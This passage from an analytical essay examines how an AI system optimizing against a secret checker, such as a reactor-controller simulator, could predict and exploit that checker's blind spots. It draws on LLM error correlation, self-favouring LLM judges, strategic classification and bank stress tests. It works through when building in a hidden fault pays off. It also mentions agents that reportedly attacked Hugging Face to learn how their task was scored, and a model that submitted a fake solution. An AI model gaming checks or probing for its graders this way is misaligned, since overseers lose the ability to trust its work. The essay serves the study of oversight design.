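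*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern more recently, when 15 models took a test on the Colombian legal system. Models that got the same question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If each model had been right 80% of the time and their errors had been independent, a majority would have been right more than 99% of the time. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. A developer who considered every objection would therefore learn of most errors, but would also get many mistaken objections.

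Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. Around 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. This shows that the models' judgments can be far from independent, although part of their agreement is legitimate because some applicants are unsuited to the job.

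### Judges that favor models like themselves

A model judging another without an answer key accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Suppose the judge also misses half of the questions the other model misses, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those. It will then accept 30% of the other model's wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that judges systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company. They underrated more accurate models because they could not recognize correct answers to questions they would have got wrong.

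Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favor models that make similar mistakes. They first had to measure similarity in a way that does not simply reward accuracy, since two accurate models will agree on most questions anyway. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

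where the expected agreement is that of two models with the same accuracies that err independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than such a pair would, and 1 means that they always agree.

Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, once with answer options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong from their own knowledge. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains much of this, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve high scores. But the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after removing the effect of accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers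 from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

The bias was generally weaker in larger judges, so better judges may reduce it. But in a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that models from different developers made more similar mistakes the more capable they were. They acknowledge that their results are correlations. Proving that similarity causes the high scores would require making a model less similar to its judge without changing its ability, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

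### Passing without predicting anything

A searcher that resembles the checker can pass by relying on its own judgment, without predicting or even considering the check. Suppose the company has one language model design the controller and another write the secret simulator, and neither accounts for fouling. The designer submits what it judges to be a good controller, but the controller depends on surfaces staying clean. The simulator, which also omits fouling, accepts it.

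Ordinary testing makes this more likely. Suppose the designer begins with a controller that has one of the three reactor faults, chosen at random. It tests the controller on a simulator it wrote itself, and starts again with another random choice whenever the test finds a problem. If its simulator comes from the same population as the company's, a controller that passes one such test will pass the secret simulator 74% of the time. If the designer writes five simulators and submits only a controller that passes all of them, that rises to 94%. A designer that knew every miss rate would reach 95%. Testing achieves nearly the same rate without that knowledge because it removes the faults that simulators usually catch and leaves the one they usually miss.

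This calculation assumes that the designer's simulators vary as much as simulators built by separate teams. If one model wrote them all and they resembled one another, using five would filter out little more than using one. But if a similar model also wrote the secret simulator, even one of the designer's simulators might predict its verdict well.

None of the measures in the previous section would detect this. The designer's reasoning would contain nothing about graders, and changing its beliefs about the grader would not change what it submitted. A searcher that did want to game the check could use the same method deliberately, by writing a quick simulator, as a busy engineer would, and then looking for what the simulator left out.

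The evidence that real designers and checkers overlap this much is indirect. Multiple-choice exams test knowledge and reasoning, and two models that pick the same wrong answer about law or physics may still make different assumptions when they build simulators. Most of the models in the two large studies also date from 2024 or earlier.

### Where people hide things

An engineer may deliberately leave fouling out of a simulator after deciding that it isn't worth the trouble of modeling. Such choices can be predictable too, and experiments on hide-and-seek show that people remain predictable even when they are trying not to be.

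In the 1990s Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller asked people to play a game with four boxes in a row, labeled A, B, A and A. One player hides a prize in a box, and the other may open one box to look for it. Each player chooses once, without practice or feedback. In theory, if either player picks a box at random, the seeker has a 25% chance of finding the prize, whatever the other player does. The table shows the choices of 53 hiders and 62 seekers, as reported in Crawford and Iriberri's *Fatal Attraction* (2007).

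| | A | B | A | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiders | 9% | 36% | 40% | 15% |
| Seekers | 13% | 31% | 45% | 11% |

Hiders and seekers both chose the third box most often. It has neither the unusual label nor a place at the end of the row, so it is the least conspicuous of the four. Because both groups favored the same boxes, a randomly matched seeker would find the prize 32% of the time. Crawford and Iriberri compare six versions of the game, some with numbered boxes and some in which the hidden object is a mine that the seeker wants to avoid. In every version the two players chose the same box more than 25% of the time, with rates of about 27% to 32% when calculated from the published percentages.

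A searcher trying to get a fault past a check is like the hider, and the developer, who cannot check everything, is like the seeker. The human hiders did worse than if they had chosen at random, like the AI system with outdated beliefs about simulators. But a hider who knew the seekers' habits would have used the last box, which only 11% of them opened. In each of the four versions with a prize, between 11% and 15% of seekers opened the last box, so a hider could have learned this from one group and used it against another.

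Crawford and Iriberri explain the pattern with level-k thinking. A level-0 player, who exists mainly in the other players' imagination, picks a conspicuous box. A level-1 hider expects that and picks the inconspicuous third box. A level-2 seeker expects the level-1 hider and looks there. A level-3 hider expects this and avoids the third box. In their estimates most people reason only a few steps, so a mixture of these types makes the third box popular with hiders and even more popular with seekers.

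Other economists dispute this explanation. Wolff (2017), in *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, measured in four experiments which boxes people find conspicuous, and found that the model does not explain their behavior when it uses those measurements. Heap, Rojo-Arjona and Sugden (2014) argued that the model does not carry over to other games, and Crawford (2018) responds to that criticism in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*. To choose the last box, a searcher needs to know only how often people open it, not why they do.

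The players in these games were trying to be unpredictable. Engineers who build a simulator usually aim instead for accuracy within a budget, so they model the effects that matter most and are easiest to describe. This is a sensible way to find ordinary mistakes, but it probably makes the effects they leave out easier to guess than a player's choice of box.

### How varied machine-written tests are

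If companies have language models write their checks, the models' habits matter as well as the engineers'. The closest measurements that Kim and colleagues review concern code and creative writing, not tests. Wu and others found in 2024 that the code a language model writes varies less than the code in its training data. Changing the prompt or the randomness settings did not restore the variety, and models trained on human feedback wrote even less varied code. Wenger and Kenett found in 2025 that on creative tasks, answers from different language models resemble each other much more than answers from different people.

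These results suggest, but don't establish, that tests written by models will also be less varied than tests written by people. Varied code can still contain the same faults. The programs in the Knight–Leveson experiment differed in structure, algorithms and length, but still failed on some of the same inputs. Two tests that look alike could also catch different faults if they use different inputs. Similarity of text is therefore only a rough guide to the share of machine-written tests that miss each fault, which is what matters for a checker.

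If one model's tests tend to repeat each other, a company's checks can be much less likely to all miss the same fault when they come from different models. Suppose that half of all models always leave fouling out of a reactor simulator and the other half always include it. If the company asked five randomly chosen models for one simulator each, and the models' choices were independent, there would be about a 3% chance that all five simulators left it out. The chance would be 50% if one randomly chosen model wrote all five. Different models also share errors, so the real figure for five models would probably be between 3% and 50%.

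## What a searcher does when it is unsure which check it faces

A searcher may know how often simulators miss each fault without knowing which simulator the company will run. It can gamble by building in a fault that the most likely simulators miss. It can hedge by submitting a controller that every plausible simulator would accept. Or it can meet the true requirement by building a controller that keeps the real tank safe. Its best choice depends mostly on how much it loses if the controller is rejected and on whether the plausible simulators all miss the same fault.

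### When a gamble pays

In the earlier calculations, the AI system lost nothing when a simulator rejected its controller. Suppose now that a fault earns it 1 point if the controller passes, because the tank then yields more product, and costs it 9 points if the simulator catches the fault. An honest controller, one with no fault, scores 0. A fault that passes with probability p is then worth

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9

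points on average, which is positive only if p exceeds 90%. A fault with a 95% chance of passing, like the fouling fault, is worth +0.5. One with an 80% chance is worth −1, so the AI system does better with an honest controller even though the fault would usually get through. For any gain G and loss L, the threshold is L/(G + L).

Partial secrecy can therefore deter a searcher. If the company draws two simulators independently, both miss the fouling fault about 90.3% of the time, and the fault's expected value to the searcher is only +0.025 points. With a third simulator, the chance falls to 86% and the value to −0.43. Without a penalty for rejection, the company needed 90 simulators to bring the chance of accepting this fault below 1%, but with the penalty, three are enough to make the searcher leave it out. If every plausible simulator missed fouling, however, the fault would be worth 1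 point no matter how large the penalty.

This works only if rejection carries a penalty that the searcher tries to avoid. If the company just throws the controller away, L is zero and any chance of passing is worth taking. The same was true for the model in the earlier programming example, because a fake solution that failed would score no worse than an honest report that failed. Threatening to retire an AI system has no effect if the system is indifferent to retirement. The company would have to attach the penalty to something the system already pursues, such as its score in training. It could apply that penalty through other checks and still keep the secret simulator unused.

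Honest controllers sometimes fail too, which weakens the deterrent. Suppose a simulator rejects 5% of honest controllers because of harmless differences from the real tank, and the company penalizes every rejection equally. An honest controller then has an expected value of −0.45, and a faulty one does better on average if its overall chance of passing exceeds 85.5%.

A penalty also makes the accuracy of the searcher's estimates more important, because without one only the ranking of the faults mattered. With the penalty, the AI system that estimated the three miss rates at 30%, 50% and 60% would build an honest controller instead of choosing the fouling fault, because none of its estimates reaches 90%. If an overconfident system thought that 99% of simulators missed the hot-feed fault, it would expect to gain 0.9 points but would lose 8 on average, since only 10% miss it. The company would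 catch the fault nine times in ten, but its secrecy would not have deterred the attempt.

### Satisfying every plausible check

Suppose the AI system has narrowed the possibilities to three simulators, and gives A a 50% chance of being the one in use, B 30% and C 20%. The table shows which hazards each can detect.

| Hazard | A (50%) | B (30%) | C (20%) | Chance that the fault passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
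| Hot feed | catches | catches | misses | 20% |
| Slow valve | catches | misses | catches | 30% |
| Fouling | misses | misses | catches | 80% |

With a penalty of 9 points, even the fouling fault isn't worth the risk. The simulators together cover all three hazards, though no single one does, so a controller has to handle all three to be certain to pass. A searcher that optimizes only for passing therefore ends up with a safe controller.

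Suppose that C also leaves out fouling. A controller that handles hot feed and a slow valve then passes all three simulators, whether or not it can cope with fouling. The searcher can keep the fouling fault and gain the point without risk, so hedging across the simulators has led it to a fault that none of them tests.

A single unusual simulator can therefore make a large difference, but only if the AI system thinks it is likely enough to be used. In the original table, the AI system avoids the fouling fault because it gives C a 20% chance. If that chance fell to 5%, the fault would pass 95% of the time and the gamble would be worth taking again.

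Hedging also reduces performance, because some plausible checkers are stricter than the true requirement. For example, a simulator might overestimate the heat of the reaction and reject any controller that runs within ten degrees of the temperature limit. A searcher that hedges against this simulator will choose a controller that runs the tank cooler and makes less product, without making the tank safer. If no simulator models fouling, the company could end up with a controller that is too cautious about temperature and still unsafe when deposits build up.

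Most searchers will do something between gambling on one checker and satisfying them all. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, describe this choice mathematically. An agent assigns a probability q(c) to each rule c that might judge it. Acceptance is worth 1, and the agent chooses the set S of rules to satisfy that maximizes

Σ q(c) − cost(S),

where the sum runs over the rules in S and cost(S) is the lowest cost of passing all of them. A small set is a gamble, and the full set is a complete hedge.

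Suppose the AI system loses 0.1 in output by handling hot feed, 0.15 by handling a slow valve and 0.3 by handling fouling. In the original table, a controller that handles only hot feed and a slow valve passes A and B, for an expected value of 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55. Handling fouling as well would guarantee acceptance but lower the expected value to 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, so the searcher ignores C. If a rejection also carried a penalty of 9, the extra 20% chance of passing would be worth 2, and the searcher would hedge completely.

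Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the computation needed to find the best set grows exponentially with the number of plausible rules. But an efficient method comes close to the best answer when passing some rules makes it easier to pass others, as when a student prepares for several mathematics exams. This is true of the reactor example, because one repair can satisfy several simulators. The company therefore can't count on the calculation being too difficult.

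### The price of hiding a rule

Research on *strategic classification* studies people who change the information a decision rule uses so that it will accept them. A loan applicant might open extra credit cards to raise a credit score without becoming more likely to repay. Earlier work assumed that applicants know the rule exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair et al., 2021) instead has applicants learn the rule from examples of past decisions.

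In a simple version, applicants with scores of 0 or more are creditworthy, and anyone can raise a score by up to 2 points. A bank that expects this sets its bar at 2. If it publishes the bar, every creditworthy applicant reaches it and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes. If it hides the bar, applicants might guess slightly too low, at 1.9. Those below 1.9 who can reach it then raise their scores to exactly 1.9, and those already above it do nothing. The bank rejects every creditworthy applicant who started below 2. If starting scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that is 48% of all applicants.

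Ghalme and colleagues define the *price of opacity* as the bank's error rate when it hides its rule minus its error rate when it publishes the rule. In a simulation like this one, the difference was about 50 percentage points when applicants had seen very few decisions. It fell to about 30 points when they had seen around 100 decisions each and then stayed there, even though their guesses about the rule were very close by then.

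They also tested the idea on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a lending website. An ordinary classifier was right 84% of the time when simulated applicants did not game it, and a classifier designed to resist gaming was almost as accurate when applicants knew its rule. Hiding the rule reduced accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions and by about 4 when each had seen 4,096. One applicant's real details would have earned approval, but she saw mostly rejections among her contacts, changed her details in response, and was turned down.

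Hiding the rule can improve accuracy, but only if it changes fewer than twice as many decisions as the published rule gets wrong. Let e be the error rate under the published rule and D the share of applicants who get a different decision when the bank hides it. Each changed decision either corrects an error or creates one. Corrections can affect at most a share e of applicants, so new errors affect at least D − e, and the error rate rises by at least D − 2e. If the published rule is wrong 5% of the time and hiding it changes 20% of decisions, hiding it lowers accuracy by at least 10 percentage points.

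Ghalme and colleagues assume that the bank designs its rule as if applicants knew it. If the bank could predict applicants' mistaken beliefs about the rule, it could allow for them. But hiding the rule makes their behavior harder for the bank to predict.

### Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances

The price of opacity counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections equally, but the reactor company would probably rather reject a safe controller than accept a dangerous one. Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding the rule changes results only from acceptance to rejection, so it never adds a wrong acceptance. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for a bar on a single score, when the bar is at least as strict as the true requirement. Telling applicants nothing about the bar never leads to more wrong acceptances than publishing it, but publishing it minimizes wrong rejections.

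One of their examples shows how much hiding the bar can help. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and applicants with 1.9 or more are qualified. The bar is at 2. An applicant gains 1 from being accepted and loses an amount equal to any increase in their score. If the developer publishes the bar, everyone above 1 raises their score to 2, so 45% of all applicants get in without being qualified.

Suppose instead that the developer says nothing, and applicants think there is a 90% chance the bar is 1.8 and a 10% chance it is 2. Going from 1.8 to 2 takes 0.2 off an applicant's payoff and adds only 0.1 in expected reward, so unqualified applicants stop at 1.8 or stay where they are, and fail. Qualified applicants start at most 0.1 below the real bar of 2, so they can make sure of passing without losing more than they gain, and every decision is correct.

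This depends on applicants giving the real bar a low probability. If they gave it a 15% chance, 2.5% of all applicants would get in wrongly. Above 20%, the extra 0.2 would be worth it, and 45% would get in wrongly, the same as if the developer had published the bar. A searcher can therefore make secrecy worthless without being sure which check it faces, since in this example it only has to consider the real one a little more than 20% likely.

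A true but incomplete statement can screen out unqualified applicants better than silence or full disclosure. In another of the paper's examples, an unqualified applicant with a score of 0 thinks the bar is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.7, with probabilities of 20%, 10% and 70%. The real bar is 0.5. If the developer says nothing, the applicant raises the score to 0.7 to be safe and passes. If the developer reveals the bar, the applicant raises the score to 0.5 and also passes. But if the developer says only that the bar is either 0.1 or 0.5, the applicant considers 0.1 twice as likely, raises the score only to 0.1 and fails.

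All these results compare a hidden rule with a published one. They don't show that a hidden rule is safe, since a searcher that already predicts that a simulator leaves out fouling would gain little from seeing the simulator.

### When to announce what a test covers

Schools face a related decision when a test can cover only part of a subject. If they announce the topics, students may ignore the rest. If they keep the topics secret, students who find learning hard may give up on all of them. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares this decision to the policing of speeding and finds that the better policy depends on how hard students find learning and how expensive monitoring is. For students who find learning hard, the school should announce exactly what the test requires.

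For example, police might be able to watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road and fine drivers 50 for each watched mile they speed on. If the police choose the miles at random and keep them secret, the expected fine for speeding is 5 per mile. A driver who gains 3 per mile from speeding will obey the limit on the whole road. A driver who gains 8 will speed everywhere, but would slow down on the 10 watched miles if the police announced them. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) reaches the related result that occasional random periods of intense surveillance can be part of the best way to minimize crime.

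The same reasoning applies to a simulator that can model only a few hazards. If the searcher loses little by avoiding each fault, the company should keep the list of hazards secret, because a small chance of detection is enough to deter all the faults. If the searcher loses a lot by avoiding faults, secrecy may deter none of them, and the company would do better to announce the most dangerous hazards and make sure the searcher handles those.

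The secret policy stops deterring the driver on any mile where he can tell that the police are unlikely to be watching. A driver who gains 3 by speeding will speed wherever the chance of being watched is below 6%, since 6% of 50 is 3. If the police avoid narrow bridges because they have nowhere to park, the driver can work this out and speed on all of them. A driver who could predict all 10 watched miles would slow down only there, as if the police had announced them.

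### Deliberately vague incentives

In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) trace the idea of using secrecy to make people prepare for everything to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. He argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study every part of a subject if they could not tell which part the examiners would test. The paper also describes how American law schools exploited a published ranking formula. Some created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures, and some cut the number of full-time students to raise their median test scores.

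Ederer and colleagues note that Lazear assumes the people facing the test have no private information. In their model, a worker has two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. The employer wants both done and pays according to how well the worker appears to do each. Workers are of two kinds, depending on which task is easier for them. If the employer announces fixed rates of pay, or even a choice of several contracts, at least one kind will do only the easier task.

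The employer can instead leave it to chance which task counts for more. In the simplest case, a coin toss after the work is finished decides which one counts at all. A worker who dislikes risk will do some of both to avoid earning little if the toss goes the wrong way. As long as the worker puts effort into both tasks, the difference between the effort on the easier task and the effort on the harder one is

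ln(λ) / (rβ),

where λ is the cost of effort on the harder task relative to the easier one, r measures the worker's dislike of risk and β is the rate of pay. Suppose that λ is 1.2 and β is 1. A very cautious worker, with r = 4, puts about 55% of the total effort into the easier task. With r = 1 the share rises to 71%, and with r at 0.4 or below it is 100%.

A searcher that maximizes its expected score has r = 0, so random weights alone would not make it hedge by working on both tasks. A penalty for rejection can still make it cautious, as in the reactor example, because there the penalty changes the expected score. A developer who relies on vague criteria therefore needs to know whether the searcher is risk-averse, or else penalize failure heavily.

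Ederer and colleagues also find cases in which announced rates are better for the employer even if the worker dislikes risk. One is when the employer knows which task is easier and can pay more for the other. Another is when balanced effort is worth less to the employer than the extra pay a cautious worker demands to accept uncertain rates. Vague incentives work best when workers strongly dislike risk, only slightly prefer one task, and produce results the employer can measure accurately.

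If the worker could predict the coin toss, they would put all their effort into the task that was going to count, and the benefit would disappear. The scheme also encourages work only on tasks that might count. If the worker knew that the employer had never paid for some third task, uncertainty about the other two would give them no reason to do it. For the reactor company, fouling is such a task if no plausible simulator includes it.

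### Secrecy as a reason to pry

A searcher that does not know which checker it faces can also try to find out, so keeping the checker secret can make it a target. METR concludes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 seem to have acted mainly to learn how their task was scored.

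The payoffs from the first example show how much a searcher gains from knowing which simulator is in use. If a single fault has an 80% chance of passing, a searcher without this knowledge builds an honest controller and scores 0. If it could find out first, it would include the fault in the 80% of cases where the simulator misses it and build an honest controller in the rest, for an average of 0.8. For the fouling fault, which has a 95% chance of passing, finding out would raise the average from 0.5 to 0.95. The gain is largest, at 0.9, for a fault with a 90% chance of passing, where a searcher that can't find out is indifferent between including the fault and building an honest controller.

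The gain is larger still in the table of three simulators. Together they cover every hazard, so the uninformed searcher scores 0. But each simulator misses at least one fault, so a searcher that knew which one was in use could always pass with a fault, scoring 1.

A penalty that deters gambling can therefore give the searcher more reason to find out which simulator the check uses. With no penalty, knowing the simulator adds nothing for the single 80% fault, because the searcher would include the fault anyway and lose nothing if it failed. Raising the penalty to 4 points removes the average gain from gambling on that fault, but raises the value of knowing the simulator from 0 to 0.8 points. A company that increases the penalty for failed guesses may also need to guard the checker more carefully.

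## Bank stress tests as a case of a secret model that became predictable

Large American banks have faced a partly secret checker for more than a decade. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, regularly estimates how much each bank would lose in a severe recession and uses the result to set how much capital the bank must hold. Capital is the shareholders' money in the bank, so it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The candidate is the bank's portfolio of loans and investments, the checker is the Fed's set of loss models, and the true requirement is that the bank survive a real crisis.

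### Public scenarios and private models

For each stress test, the Federal Reserve publishes a hypothetical recession scenario. In 2014 each scenario gave the values of 28 economic and financial variables over nine quarters. Fed staff then use models and data on each bank's holdings to project its losses and revenue, and calculate how far its capital would fall as a share of its risk-weighted assets. That fall makes up most of the bank's *stress capital buffer*, the capital it must hold on top of the ordinary minimum. If the capital ratio fell from 12% to 9% at a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, the buffer would include 3% of those assets, or $30 billion. In the June 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected a fall of 1.6 percentage points for the banks as a group, smaller than in recent years.

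A portfolio rated safer by the models therefore lets a bank pay more to its shareholders. For this reason the Fed long kept the models partly secret, even though it published the scenarios. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) reports that the Fed at first gave only a broad description of its models. From 2019 it also explained some equations and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still held back the full models. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, argued in 2016 that full disclosure would let banks "take risks in areas not well-captured by the stress test". Such risks correspond to the fouling that the reactor simulator leaves out.

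Banks complained that even their best efforts to prepare could end in an unexpected and costly failure. Leitner and Williams take this complaint seriously because of evidence that uncertainty about which mortgages would qualify for favorable treatment under another rule led banks to lend less.

### Nearly the same losses two years running

The results were predictable despite the secrecy. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, used only published results from the tests of 2009, 2012, 2013 and 2014. For the 18 banks that took part every time, they compared the projected losses on each kind of loan with those of the year before. The correlation was 0.96 between 2012 and 2013, and 0.99 between 2013 and 2014. Even trading losses were similar from year to year for the six banks that had to report them throughout, although trading portfolios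 change much faster than loans.

Much of this comes from the size of the banks. In 2014 projected loan losses ranged from $0.5 billion at one bank to $55.5 billion at another, so someone who knew only which banks were big could have forecast the dollar figures fairly well. Loss rates, which divide the loss by the amount lent, remove the effect of size. The correlation between 2013 and 2014 loss rates was 0.74 over all banks and loan types, or 0.90 without one extreme value for a small set of business loans at Goldman Sachs. It was 0.98 for credit cards but only 0.41 for junior mortgages, which are second loans on a house. Loss rates for every type of loan had become more predictable since the previous pair of years.

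The 2014 results also allowed a comparison between two scenarios, one "adverse" and one "severely adverse". With 28 variables over nine quarters, each scenario consists of 252 numbers, which leaves plenty of room for the two to hurt different loans. Glasserman and Tangirala plotted each bank's loss rates in one scenario against its rates in the other, with up to seven loan types per bank, and fitted a straight line. They measured the fit with R², which is

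R² = 1 − (squared errors of the line) / (squared errors of a flat average),

where both sums run over the loan types. The flat average is a forecast that gives every loan type the bank's mean loss rate. An R² of 0 means that the line is no better than this forecast, and 1 means that it passes through every point. The average over 30 banks was 0.96, so the line's typical error was only a fifth as large as that of the flat average.

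For Bank of America, the line was 1.25 times the adverse loss rate plus 0.65 percentage points, so any kind of loan that lost 4% in the milder recession would lose about 5.7% in the harsher one. The 252 numbers in effect amounted to one, the severity of the recession.

Fitting a line to only seven points inflates R² slightly, since unrelated data would give about 0.17 on average. A more serious objection is that credit cards lose more than mortgages in almost any recession, so we would expect a rising line through the loan types anyway. Glasserman and Tangirala therefore also compared banks within each loan type, and R² was still at least 0.90 for every type. They find this puzzling, because real portfolios should respond to shocks in more complicated ways, and conclude that the pattern probably reflects the testing process more than the losses banks would actually suffer.

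They are less surprised that results repeat from year to year. Banks' portfolios change slowly, the Fed's scenarios resemble earlier ones, and its models need fewer revisions as they mature. Banks also have reason to avoid investments that attract high capital requirements and to align their own risk estimates with the Fed's.

Glasserman and Tangirala also looked for signs that investors had learned something from the 2014 results. The correlation between a bank's loss rate and its market-adjusted share price movement the next day was only 0.12. This is weak evidence that investors learned little, because with 17 banks a correlation would have to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, and the Fed announced other news at the same time, including its rejection of Citigroup's capital plan.

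Later evidence suggests that the capital requirement was less stable than the loan losses. In April 2025 the Fed proposed averaging each bank's results over two years, citing year-to-year volatility (Federal Reserve, 2025). A bank could have a good idea of its loan losses and still misjudge its requirement, because the requirement also depends on revenue, and on both relative to the bank's size. Even between 2013 and 2014, projected pre-tax income as a share of assets had a correlation of only 0.72, though one bank, Ally, accounted for much of the discrepancy.

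### What a bank can do with such a forecast

A bank can forecast its result without gaming the test. If it held the same loans for two years and the Fed ran similar models on a similar recession, the projected losses would be similar whether or not the bank was honest. Glasserman and Tangirala accept that a predictable test may be working properly, since capital should change slowly when portfolios change slowly.

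To game the test, a bank also has to predict how its result would change if it replaced one group of loans with another that is just as risky but for which the Fed's models project smaller losses. It can't learn this from last year's result for its old portfolio. The published figures for other banks help somewhat, because they show how the models treated other mixtures of loans, but only in broad categories such as credit cards or commercial property.

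The banks also saw results every year, in far more detail than the accept or reject that the reactor company might reveal. A table of loss rates for 18 banks has too many possible values for the limit on leakage to be useful. The stress tests show that a checker with hundreds of inputs and confidential equations can still behave in a simple way that outsiders can recover from a few years of results, but they don't show that anyone can predict a secret checker without queries.

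Glasserman and Tangirala worry mainly that once the test is routine, banks may choose their portfolios to pass that particular test and so build up risks that are harder to detect. The simplest remedy they suggest is to make the two scenarios differ in kind, not only in severity. The Fed could also use many more scenarios or, most ambitiously, simulate how trouble at one bank spreads to others. All three changes would make the test both broader and less predictable. Hiding the existing models more carefully would do neither, because the forecasts never used them.

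### When a regulator should hide its model

Leitner and Williams treat the choice between publishing and hiding a model as a game between one bank and one regulator. The bank can buy a safe asset or a risky one. It knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only its model's estimate, which tends to be higher when the true value is higher. The bank always passes if it buys the safe asset, but if it buys the risky one, it passes only if the estimate reaches a pass mark that the bank knows in advance.

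The bank wants to hold the risky asset whatever its quality, because others bear part of the cost if it fails in a crisis. Society benefits only if the asset would hold enough of its value. A bank that fails the test must switch to the safe asset and also bears a cost c, such as a fall in its share price. If the bank gains u from the risky asset, it takes the risk when its chance of passing is at least c/(u + c). The same threshold applies to the AI system deciding whether to gamble on a fault.

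If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank knows whether it would pass. It then buys the risky asset whenever the estimate is high enough, gaming the test when it knows that the estimate is wrong and the asset is bad. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to judge its chances of passing from the quality of the asset. It avoids bad assets because they usually fail the test, but a bank with a lot to lose may also avoid good ones because they sometimes fail too.

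An invented example shows both effects. Suppose bad, fair and good loans are equally common and, if made, are worth −3, +2 and +3 to society, respectively. The bank gains 1 from any loan that passes. A strict test passes 30% of bad loans, 60% of fair ones and 90% of good ones. An easier test passes 50%, 85% and 98%, and a very strict one passes 15%, 40% and 80%. The last column of the table gives the average benefit to society per loan the bank considers.

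| Cost of failing | Test | What the regulator reveals | Loans the bank tries to make | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strict | Its estimate | Any that will pass | 1.00 |
| 1 | Strict | Nothing | Fair and good | 1.30 |
| 4 | Strict | Nothing | Good only | 0.90 |
| 4 | Easier | Nothing | Fair and good | 1.55 |
| 0.25 | Strict | Nothing | All | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | Very strict | Nothing | Fair and good | 1.07 |
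| 0.25 | Strict | Only whether the estimate is very high | Fair and good, and bad ones with very high estimates | 1.15 |

When failing the test costs the bank 1, secrecy works well. When failing costs 4, the bank needs an 80% chance of passing to make a loan, so it stops making fair loans and secrecy becomes worse than publication. The regulator can fix this by making the test easier, so that the bank makes fair loans again but still finds bad ones too risky. Leitner and Williams prove more generally that a regulator free to choose the pass mark always does better with full secrecy than with full disclosure.

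A third policy can be better still when failing costs the bank little. The regulator keeps the strict test and tells the bank only when an estimate is high enough to pass the very strict one. Without these announcements, a bank with a failure cost of 0.25 will try any loan with at least a 20% chance of passing, including bad ones. The very strict test would prevent this, but it would also reject many fair and good loans. Under the third policy, the bank games the test when it hears an announcement, making those loans whatever their quality. If it hears nothing, a bad loan has only an 18% chance of passing, so the bank doesn't make it. Leitner and Williams find that this policy suits banks with a strong appetite for risk, while secrecy with an easy test suits cautious ones.

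Their preference for secrecy has limits. Full disclosure is better than full secrecy if the regulator has to apply one pass mark to banks that differ enough from each other. The regulator must also be able to commit in advance, since it will sometimes have to fail a bank for an investment it would rather approve. And the Fed shows how its models treat sample portfolios, which could lead banks to buy the same assets.

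For a well-informed searcher, the most important assumption is that the bank's only clue to the regulator's estimate is the asset's true quality. Under that assumption, fear of failing pushes the bank towards good loans. Suppose instead that half of the bad loans are of a type that the model overrates, and that 55% of this type pass, compared with 5% of the other bad loans. The overall pass rate for bad loans is still 30%. If the penalty for failing is 1, a bank that cannot tell the types apart makes no bad loans, but one that can will make the overrated ones. The benefit to society then falls from 1.30 to 1.03, close to the 1.00 under full disclosure. The regulator has revealed nothing, but it loses most of the benefit of secrecy because the bank knows where models of this sort go wrong.

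### The published test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The United States had already tried a fully published model before the financial crisis. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight regulated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee home mortgages. It used a stress test to set how much capital they needed, and published the full model in 2001. In July 2008 the regulator still described both companies as adequately capitalized. The government took control of them two months later and eventually put in about $190 billion.

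*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) examined the part of the model that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages and found two faults, each of which made the model seriously underestimate losses. The regulator never updated the model's equations and parameters while the rule was in force, although the mortgage market changed a great deal, and its scenario for house prices was too mild.

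Neither fault depends on companies gaming the model. A secret model with the same old parameters would have missed the same losses, so the case is poor evidence that publication lets companies cheat. It is better evidence against the idea that publishing a model gets it corrected, because outsiders had seven years to point out that the parameters were out of date, and the regulator did not change them.

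### The Fed opens its models

In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would make its test more transparent, and banking groups sued it the same month. The American Bankers Association was one of the plaintiffs, and its ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports that they challenged the test as too opaque. In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing its model documentation and scenarios every year and asking for public comment on any material change to the models.

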